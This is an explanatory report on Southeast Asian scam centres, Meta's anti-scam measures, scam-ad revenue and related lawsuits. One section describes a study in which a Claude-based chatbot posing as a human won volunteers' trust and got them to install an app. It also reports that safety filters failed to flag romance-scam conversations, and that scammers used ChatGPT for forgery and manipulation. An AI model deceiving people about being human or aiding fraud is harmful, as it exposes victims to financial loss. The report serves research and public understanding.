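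Accounts also differ on how closely the arrests were linked to the joint week. Meta wrote in its main announcement that the effort "led to" the arrests, but *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), a companion post, says only that the effort contributed to them. Thairath likewise reported that the information had helped the police. The weaker claim is more plausible, because police usually need more than a few days to identify a suspect, gather evidence and obtain a warrant. They had probably begun work on at least some of these cases before the foreign officers arrived.

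Without the charges or any account of the suspects' roles, it is also impossible to tell how many of the 21 people arrested were organisers, minor helpers or people acting under threat. The people running the compounds pressure some captives into recruiting others.

### The participants' case for working this way

The participants argue mainly that no company or police force can see a whole scam by itself. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that by sharing information they could act "faster and more effectively than any of us can do alone", according to Axios. Gregory Kang of the Singapore Police Force said scam groups exploit online platforms and operate in several jurisdictions, so police and companies have to share information early. Nick Sharp of Britain's National Crime Agency said fraudsters can reach British victims from anywhere in the world.

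Meta makes the argument more fully in its threat report, which divides a scam into five stages: obtaining equipment, preparing accounts, winning people's trust, taking their money and laundering it.

Meta sees most during the second and third stages, when scammers prepare their accounts and approach people. By the time someone pays, the conversation has often moved to another service, and banks see more than Meta does. Police hear from victims later still. Meta argues that sharing information helps because evidence from the end of one scam can help it recognise the start of the next. Earlier action also raises the scammers' costs and reduces the danger to users.

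Arrests add the threat of prison, which Meta cannot impose and which gives scammers a reason to stop. A scammer who only loses an account can open another. Meta describes arrests as increasing the "real-world risk" for criminals. Police Lieutenant General Jirabhop Bhuridej of the ACSC made the same argument more bluntly, calling the operation a "clear message to criminals" that the Thai police and their partners would keep pursuing them. After another joint operation in May, Jirabhop again argued that no single agency could solve transnational scams, The Nation (2026) reported.

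Brigadier General Roberto Pasaribu, the Indonesian officer, thanked the partners for insights that had strengthened their collective ability to deal with online scams. This benefit could outlast the week if officers keep using the contacts they made, but counts of accounts or arrests would not measure it.

The argument about shared information is persuasive, and the FIRE cases support it. Meta vice president Chris Sonderby's claim that such work disrupts crime "at its source" has less support. Removing an account before it contacts anyone stops that account early but leaves the people, buildings and money behind it in place, and the participants reported no compound raids or seizures of funds during the March week. The deterrent effect of the 21 arrests is also hard to assess while nobody knows what happened to the suspects.

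The participants' own reasoning also suggests that too few companies took part. Agranovich described scam groups that run campaigns across many platforms, yet Meta and LINE were the only companies the participants named. On 16 March, five days after announcing the results, Meta signed a voluntary accord against scams at a United Nations fraud summit in Vienna. Meta's companion post listed eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, but not LINE or Telegram, which scammers and their money launderers use.

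The Thai police expected the groups to try to return. According to The Nation, the ACSC planned to investigate the groups' money trails next to stop them from regrouping under new online identities.

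## AI in the scams and in Meta's defences

When Meta published the results from Bangkok on 11 March 2026, it also announced three tools that warn people about possible scams. Meta said some scammers' accounts pass its automated checks because scammers may not misuse a new account straight away. The warnings are for the people those accounts then approach.

### The warnings on Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger

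The Facebook alert, which Meta was still testing in March, appears when someone sends a friend request to an account that looks suspicious or receives one from it. One sign is having few mutual friends. According to Thurrott's *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools on WhatsApp, Facebook, and Messenger*, another is a profile country that doesn't match the account's apparent location, and the alert can also show when the account was created. The user can then reject the request or block the sender.

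These signs fit many scam-centre profiles. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows one that scammers in Cambodia ran in a British influencer's name. But the alert probably works less well against a hijacked account, which has a real history and real friends. Scammers can also let accounts age before using them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, which someone had apparently stockpiled so that they would look old and legitimate by the time scammers used them. Some warnings will also be false alarms, for instance about an emigrant whose profile still lists their old country.

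The WhatsApp warning deals with account theft. WhatsApp lets people use one account on several devices, and scammers trick them into linking the scammer's device. For example, scammers may ask people to vote in a talent competition that requires a code or a QR scan. The scammer can then read the victim's messages and write to their contacts. Victims may not notice because they usually keep access to their account, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta rolls out anti-scam tools across WhatsApp, Facebook, and Messenger* (2026).

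WhatsApp now shows a warning when "behavioral signals" make a linking request look suspicious, and tells the user where the request comes from. Meta has not listed the signals. The location could be the most useful part, since someone in Leeds has good reason to stop if the request comes from Cambodia, but a scammer can hide it by disguising the connection. The warning also does not protect people who chat willingly with a scammer, as victims of investment fraud do.

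Meta began testing scam detection in Messenger in October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools for WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025), and extended it to more countries in March 2026. If a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, Messenger warns the user and offers an AI review of the recent messages. If the review finds a likely scam, the user gets an explanation and advice to block or report the account.

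The AI review covers only messages that the user agrees to share. This protects private conversations, but people who already trust a scammer may see no reason to share theirs. Meta's announcement does not explain how Messenger spots a suspicious pattern before the user shares anything, though the software may do this on the user's phone. The focus on new contacts is another limit, because an investment scammer may wait weeks before mentioning money.

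Meta does not appear to have published any measurements of the three tools' effects. A useful test would compare people who saw a warning with similar people who did not, and count how many in each group went on to reply, pay or lose an account. Meta's August report gives no such figures.

The August report describes another tool, Sago, a free chatbot that the company Mythos Labs built on Meta's Llama language model. Since December 2025, people in Southeast Asia have been able to forward a suspicious message or job offer to Sago through WhatsApp or Messenger and ask whether it is a scam. Sago works in more than 40 languages, including Thai and Burmese. Users asked about job scams more than any other kind, so the chatbot may reach some people before they travel to a compound. Meta reports that many users came back, but it doesn't report how many people used Sago or how often its answers were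 right.

### What Meta removed in 2025

Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. These ads came from scammers of every kind, not only scam centres. That year Meta also disabled 10.9 million accounts and removed 600,000 Pages and 112,000 advertising accounts, all tied to scam centres.

The 92 per cent is a share of the ads that Meta removed, so it does not measure what proportion of all scam ads Meta's systems catch. It does show that Meta relies mainly on those systems rather than on complaints. Even an ad that nobody reports can reach thousands of people.

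In December 2025 Meta also announced that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months, according to PPC Land. That comes closer to measuring what users experience, though it depends on people recognising a scam and reporting it. Meta warns against relying on reports alone. Donors to a fake charity, for example, may never learn they were cheated.

The same difficulty affects a later result. Meta's detection systems contributed to a drop of more than 80 per cent in user reports about the celebrities whom scammers impersonate most. But scammers had meanwhile begun to pose as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check, and this switch may explain some of the drop.

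Meta has promised fuller data on fraud, and wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was only beginning to share such figures. JawaPos' *Meta Kerahkan AI untuk Berburu Penipu Digital* (2026) reported in June that Meta had deleted 120 million fake accounts in five months with the help of AI. That figure and the total for scam-centre accounts do not show a trend, because fake accounts are a much wider category.

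### How Meta finds scammers and checks advertisers

Meta's software examines what an account posts and how it behaves. AI systems look for impersonators by analysing text, images and context together for signs such as a misleading biography or invented praise from fans. Other systems follow links to find websites that imitate real companies. In Taiwan, Meta compared newly registered web addresses with the names of well-known convenience stores and blocked more than 10,000 lookalikes, some before scammers had used them on its platforms.

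Account behaviour can expose a network even when its posts look harmless. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts to find targets for a gift-card fraud. The operators presented the accounts as being in many countries but ran a large share of them from a small number of devices, and Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The operators put coded strings in many posts, probably to track their campaigns.

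The dormant accounts from Pakistan were harder to find because they had done almost nothing. Their names helped to identify them, because a program had apparently generated Hindi names without following the language's rules, and some were impossible to pronounce.

Meta argues that such methods still work when AI makes the scammers' messages more convincing. This is plausible, since fluent English does not hide that one phone is running dozens of accounts. But Meta's evidence comes from the networks it caught, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed.

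Automated enforcement also makes mistakes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts in error and that owners who appealed often faced another AI system. The report concerned moderation in general rather than scam centres, but the same trade-off applies to fraud, because software that acts on weaker evidence catches more scammers and more innocent people. Meta requires its systems to reach a set level of certainty before it bans an advertiser.

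Advertiser verification checks who is paying for an ad. Whether an advertiser must be verified depends on where the ads run, whether the advertiser has broken Meta's rules before, and how easily that type of ad can be abused. In March, verified advertisers accounted for 70 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue. Meta wants to reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026 and expects the rest to come from low-risk businesses, such as local ice cream shops.

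The target is a share of revenue, so the last 10 per cent could include a large number of unverified small advertisers who each pay little. Verification also depends on how good the identity check is. Scam centres already buy other people's identity documents to set up profiles, and Meta has seen scammers use AI to invent businesses with websites, email trails and paperwork. A verified name does not prove that an advertiser is honest, but it makes fraud more expensive and gives investigators a lead.

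### What scam centres use AI for

The best-documented uses of AI in scam centres are translation and writing. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with the compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they were told to hide their location while using it. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese state.

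Workers used ChatGPT to translate, polish their style and draft replies from the victim's earlier messages. The researchers found the 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, not by random sampling, so their unanimous answer does not prove that every compound uses AI. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found similar uses. It reported in *Scam operations* (2025) that networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria mostly used its models for simple tasks such as translation, and fitted them into existing scams rather than inventing new ones.

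Translation may still let the centres reach people whose languages their workers don't speak. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a fake-job network, probably in Cambodia, that produced recruitment messages in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

AI also helps scammers play several characters at once. One network, probably in Cambodia, invited targets to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts discussed investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in a single block.

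Scammers also use AI to forge documents for other frauds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, covers a network that probably worked in or near the Cambodian border town of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some posed as police and demanded fines, as in digital arrest scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that invented law firms offering to recover scam victims' money, and generated fake membership cards for a bar association.

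The evidence on altered faces and voices is less detailed. At least three-quarters of the 34 interviewees said the work involved synthetic media, such as software that changed a scammer's face during a short video call meant to reassure the victim. The Nation Thailand's *Cambodian scammers use AI to deceive victims across Asia-Pacific region* (2025) reports that Meta had found Cambodian networks using fake videos of famous people. UN News (2026) also reports voice cloning.

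JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) described such fakes, known as deepfakes, as a tool of large-scale scams. These sources show that scam centres use deepfakes, but not how many victims paid because of one. Not every deepfake comes from a scam centre. OECD's *AI Deepfake Scams Target Investors on Meta Platforms* (2026) records official warnings in North Carolina and Hawaii about fake investment ads but does not trace the ads to Southeast Asia.

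Managers also use AI to run the centres. At one site, very probably in Myanmar, staff used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. The Poipet network recorded workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some of its conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. An AI company may therefore hold evidence about captives as well as fraud. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and passed information on it to the authorities and other companies.

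A few networks have gone further and used software to talk to victims. In the clearest case, which OpenAI described in February 2026, scammers who were very likely in Cambodia placed social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where the scammers used both human staff and automated messages. A "mentor" then pressed the men to make larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

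Scammers can also buy such tools. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported on a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. The bot was for sale on Telegram and helped users manipulate victims in several languages, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*.

AI companies see only what happens on their own systems, so they can't detect scammers who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Potential victims use chatbots too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them, and it counted millions of these checks a month.

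### A week of chatting with a language model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win a stranger's trust as well as a person can. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that only one partner was a person and that the other was a program running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

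Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading app in a real scam. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it.

The volunteers trusted the model more than the human. The difference in the overall trust score was statistically significant (p = 0.007), as were the differences in emotional trust and in the feeling of connection. The model also scored higher on reliability and trust in online communication, but not significantly. 46 per cent of the volunteers installed the app at the model's request, and 18 per cent at the human's.

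With 22 people, those percentages mean that about ten agreed to the model's request and four to the human's. The same people answered both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. With any less overlap, the figure is at least 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The requests also differed, as the human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. The study therefore offers stronger evidence on trust than on compliance.

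The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The volunteers came mostly from a university community, had to keep chatting and risked no money. Real scams last longer and ask victims for much more. But stronger models have appeared since the experiment, so its results may understate what scammers could now do.

After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who had voiced doubts during the week had accepted the program's excuses. Perhaps the volunteers had also noticed more than they let on, but their suspicions did not stop them from trusting the program.

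The researchers then tested three filters that developers use to block harmful text. They generated 250 conversations imitating the friendly early stages of a romance and investment scam, and had experts check a sample. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 per cent of comparable tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. The filters from OpenAI and Google did not correctly identify any of the romance scams either.

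The test did not include Messenger's scam detection, which may use other methods. But it suggests that any tool that reads only recent messages will have difficulty with the early part of a romance scam, which looks like an ordinary friendship. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments.

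### Whether AI could replace the workers

Most of the work in a scam centre is writing messages. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent found targets and gained their trust, while the rest handled payments, technology and management. If software took over all the chatting, a division of that size might need only about 40 people. They could work from ordinary flats, which police would find harder to spot than a walled compound.

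Gressel and colleagues predict that syndicates will move in this direction as AI gets cheaper and raids make compounds riskier. Their interviewees described small trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several victims at once, but none reported a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, so it may no longer hold.

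Other obstacles have little to do with the price of AI. Managers gave the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most skilled staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Scammers also need bank accounts, plausible companies and ways to launder the money. In August 2026 Meta found that scammers were using AI at every stage, but that no scam was fully automated, largely because of these financial steps. It also had not seen scammers make extensive use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

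The compounds might still hold workers even if AI is cheap and capable, because operators also profit from ransoms and from selling captives. If AI lets each worker handle more victims, a manager may keep the workers and cheat more people. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to write to victims, forge documents and keep staff records, yet it was still hiring. It also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in the town, with flights, meals and accommodation included.

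## Meta's income from scam ads and the lawsuits over it

Meta earns money when a scammer buys an ad, but earns nothing directly from a scammer's free profile. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about its income from scam ads. The stories helped Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham win a Pulitzer Prize, and their text is on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

### What Meta estimated

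In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Not all of this is scam money, because the category includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta separately estimated that it showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them, roughly 4 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

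The 15 billion must be showings rather than separate ads, since each ad would have earned Meta only about an eighth of a cent. The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026) compares the 15 billion with the 159 million scam ads Meta removed in 2025, but the two numbers are not comparable because one ad can be shown thousands of times.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found that the true number was lower, but declined to give it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes a Meta statement that puts the share below 10 per cent, without giving an exact figure.

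Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. This drop is harder to interpret because people may stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't respond. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. That estimate did not cover reports of scam ads.

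### The limits on enforcement

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent probability of fraud. If the software's estimates are accurate, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90 per cent are fraudsters, yet Meta went on selling ads to all of them. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large customers, called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

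In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. By comparison, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that posed a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure.

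Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge seems to have treated it as a limit, telling staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails".

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators, and Meta's leaders had decided to tighten checks on advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

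Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. However, its total revenue is growing. It reached nearly $201 billion in 2025, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement from a law firm that is suing Meta. A 7.3 per cent share of that would be about $14.7 billion. Meta does not appear to have said whether it met the 2025 target.

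### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more for ads, a practice it calls "penalty bids". Advertisers bid for ad space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. Those who look suspicious but fall below the threshold for a ban must pay more to win.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest shop would pay $10 to show an ad 1,000 times. Fraudster A takes $15 from victims per 1,000 showings, and fraudster B takes $12. Without a penalty, both can outbid the shop at just over $10 and still profit, so Meta earns about $20 from 2,000 scam showings. If Meta raises the price for suspected fraudsters by 40 per cent, each must pay about $14. B would lose money and drops out, while A still makes a dollar. Scam showings fall by half, but Meta's income from them falls by only 30 per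 cent, and Meta can sell B's place to someone else.

In this example, the penalty drives out the less profitable fraud and leaves the one that takes more from its victims. A penalty of 60 per cent would drive out both. Reuters did not report how large the real penalty was.

Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. Critics mainly object that Meta kept selling ads to people it thought were probably criminals.

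Beijing Tengze Technology, for example, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules on deceptive practices, but it charged the company higher prices instead of cutting it off. Meta says it later ended the relationship but gives no date. Reuters visited the area of the company's registered address and found that the address did not exist.

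### The ads bought from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. These ads earned Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of that money, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

A special anti-fraud team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share was back to about 16 per cent.

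Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024, after finding that half of the advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules. But the share still rose, and Stone's account does not explain why Meta gave up an approach that had halved that share.

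The way Meta sells ads in China helps fraudsters. Eleven large agencies place most of the ads and often rent their accounts to smaller agencies, so Meta may not know who the customer is. When software flags an ad from a protected agency account, the ad stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly under this protection. One employee, asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing only accounts responsible for about a tenth of the spending. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

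Horwitz tested the system by buying ads that promised a 10 per cent weekly return. Three agencies accepted the work after Horwitz told them the ads broke Meta's rules. More than 20,000 people saw the ads.

### Laws that require identity checks

Regulators have mainly pressed Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. They also thought Meta could do it in any country in less than six weeks, but the company chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

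Taiwan first required checks on financial advertisers, then extended them to all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, Taiwanese regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported a 96 per cent fall in investment scam ads, though it had also introduced other measures, including its own software for scanning ads. But in Meta's tests, verification alone immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar law.

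When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the same ads more often in other countries. Staff concluded that Meta would only move scams to other countries unless it enforced verification worldwide.

Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. But Meta's staff had drawn up a "playbook" for doing so, in which they advised offering voluntary checks first and then asking for more time. Staff also repeated the searches regulators were likely to make in Meta's public library of ads and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone said, correctly, that this removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well, but it also made the sample that regulators saw cleaner than the rest.

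Meta planned to announce a goal of verifying all advertisers in 2025, then cancelled the announcement. After the Reuters stories, it set a target for verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its revenue by the end of 2026. Laws making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it more. Its staff calculated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost as much as $9.3 billion.

### The consumer-protection suits

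The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The territory's attorney general accused the company of deliberately profiting from scam ads and failing to protect children, according to Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly all US states over harm to children, but the Virgin Islands case continued. Simon (2026), in *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*, reported on 1 September that Meta wanted the court to dismiss the case and halt discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The judge had not yet ruled on discovery. Meta says Reuters saw a misleading selection of its documents, and discovery is the most likely way for a court to see the rest.

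The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a non-profit group, sued on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., on 21 April. It argues that Meta misled them by promising to fight scams while charging risky advertisers more. Its announcement describes the whole $16 billion as income from scam ads, which the documents do not support. Meta's defence relies on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users publish. The federation answered in July that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled.

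Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, also sued Meta on 11 May, on behalf of all Californians. Its lawyers allege that Meta's AI tools help to create scam ads and that its software steers them towards people who have clicked on such ads before. They also allege that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to meet revenue targets. They make this last claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet support with direct evidence (Quartz, 2026). Meta replied that the county relied on reporting that "distorts our motives".

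On 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office accuses Meta of breaking the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that the state wants Meta to pay penalties, compensate consumers and give up its profits from the ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded".

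These four cases all draw on the same Reuters reporting, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one case would be. An older case in Australia does not depend on that reporting. The country's consumer regulator has pursued Meta since March 2022 over cryptocurrency scam ads that used the faces of well-known Australians, and in 2023 Meta failed to have the case dismissed.

### When Meta is liable for someone else's ad

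Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided (Stieber, 2024). If a scammer writes a false ad and Meta only shows it, a victim will usually have no case against Meta. Users and investors have therefore tried to base their claims on Meta's own conduct.

One group of Facebook users is suing Meta, claiming that it broke a promise in its terms of service to take "appropriate action" when it learns of harmful content. Judge Jeffrey White first dismissed the suit under Section 230. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the contract claims because suing a company for breaking its own promise does not treat it as a publisher. The court did not decide whether the terms contained a binding promise. White then decided that they did, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely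 Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*.

The dispute has since returned to the Ninth Circuit, where the users argued in July 2026 that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off Facebook (MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)). Meta answered in September that it never promised the "impossible task" of protecting everyone from misleading content, and that "appropriate action" in its terms warns users that it may remove their posts (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Another federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, has also read the terms as placing duties mainly on users. The Ninth Circuit's ruling could decide whether many other victims can sue.

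In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors argued that Meta helped to write scam ads, alleging that Advantage+, its AI tool for advertisers, had generated some of the text and images. The investors had lost money in a "pump and dump", in which fraudsters drive up the price of a cheap share by persuading others to buy it, then sell their own shares. The ads showed well-known business figures such as Kevin O'Leary promoting a private investment group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026).

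Seeborg ruled in March 2026 that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true. The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in similar ads. They had argued only that Meta's software spread the ads, and he considered that software neutral. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that Section 230 may therefore give little protection to new material that an AI model produces.

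Horwitz's test makes the investors' allegation more plausible. In an already suspicious ad, Horwitz had asked only whether readers wanted a 10 per cent weekly return. Advantage+, an automated tool, suggested adding the false claim that they could earn "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it knew nothing about the ads because software had reviewed them. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the ruling skips the hard question of when a company "knows" something that only its software has examined. The same question arises with penalty bids, since Meta's software must rate an advertiser as suspicious before it can raise the price.

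In June, however, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. If Meta's statements had persuaded people to buy shares, the law barred the suit, and if they had not, Meta had not caused the losses. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases involving nearly $30 million in investor losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

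In August, Meta again invoked Section 230, seeking dismissal of the impersonated advisers' suit (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). The judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*, but no final ruling seems to have followed. In June, a federal judge had dismissed a suit over fraudulent property ads (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*).

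Meta has therefore won most of the recent rulings, but the courts decided them on legal grounds, without ruling on whether the Reuters findings are accurate. The government suits may do better because they rely largely on what Meta told consumers and how it ran its own business. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three users sued in September over ads for fake cryptocurrency schemes. They may also avoid the securities bar, which mainly concerns investments traded on national exchanges.

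### Scam ads and the joint weeks

When Santa Clara County and Rhode Island sued Meta, the company cited its partnerships with law enforcement and the scam ads it had removed as evidence that it takes fraud seriously. The Next Web considered the accounts disabled in March and the 21 arrests alongside Meta's internal documents, and concluded instead that Meta had measured its scam problem and chosen to protect its revenue.

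Both views can be partly right, because Meta loses almost no income when it disables a fake profile but loses a paying customer when it bans an advertiser. Meta's removal of 150,000 accounts is therefore weak evidence of how it treats advertisers. Its conduct towards advertisers also does not mean that the accounts were harmless or the arrests unimportant.

Scam ads and scam-centre accounts also overlap only partly. Scam centres do buy ads, but Meta's income from banned ads also came from illegal casinos and sellers of fake health supplements, many of which may have no connection with the compounds. Much of what the compounds do, such as sending messages from fake profiles, involves no ads. Meta calls such unpaid fraud "organic" and estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion attempts a day, more than the 15 billion scam ads. Reuters did not report how much of the advertising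 income came from scam centres.

Some of Meta's partners in Bangkok have also been its critics or the targets of its lobbying. Meta used its playbook for opposing regulation in Thailand, Australia and the United States, among other places. Singapore's police took part in the March operation, but the country's home affairs ministry has accused Meta of putting profits before users' safety.

Meta's rules can limit what police achieve by giving it information. In autumn 2024, the Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore. Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its policies. The rest, including fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

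## Larger operations from May to December 2026

In March 2026, Meta and LINE were the only companies publicly taking part in the joint week. In May, American officials brought in companies whose services scammers use for other parts of their work, including a cryptocurrency exchange, a web host and a satellite internet provider. In October, the partners turned to West Africa, where local police could raid a compound themselves. In December, they went back to Bangkok and put more effort into cutting the compounds' internet connections.

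### May 2026: Washington and Bangkok

The third operation lasted two weeks. The Strike Force held meetings in Washington from 18 to 21 May, according to a Justice Department statement. The companies there included Meta, Apple, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the hosting company Zenlayer, and two firms that trace online crime, Silent Push and TRM Labs. Police from Thailand, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand also attended.

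The Royal Thai Police hosted the second week in Bangkok from 25 May. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* lists police from ten countries besides Thailand and the United States. Unlike the March list, it includes Malaysia and Sri Lanka but not Singapore. Meta mentioned no other company in Bangkok, so the Washington week seems to have dealt mainly with the companies' services and the Bangkok week with suspects.

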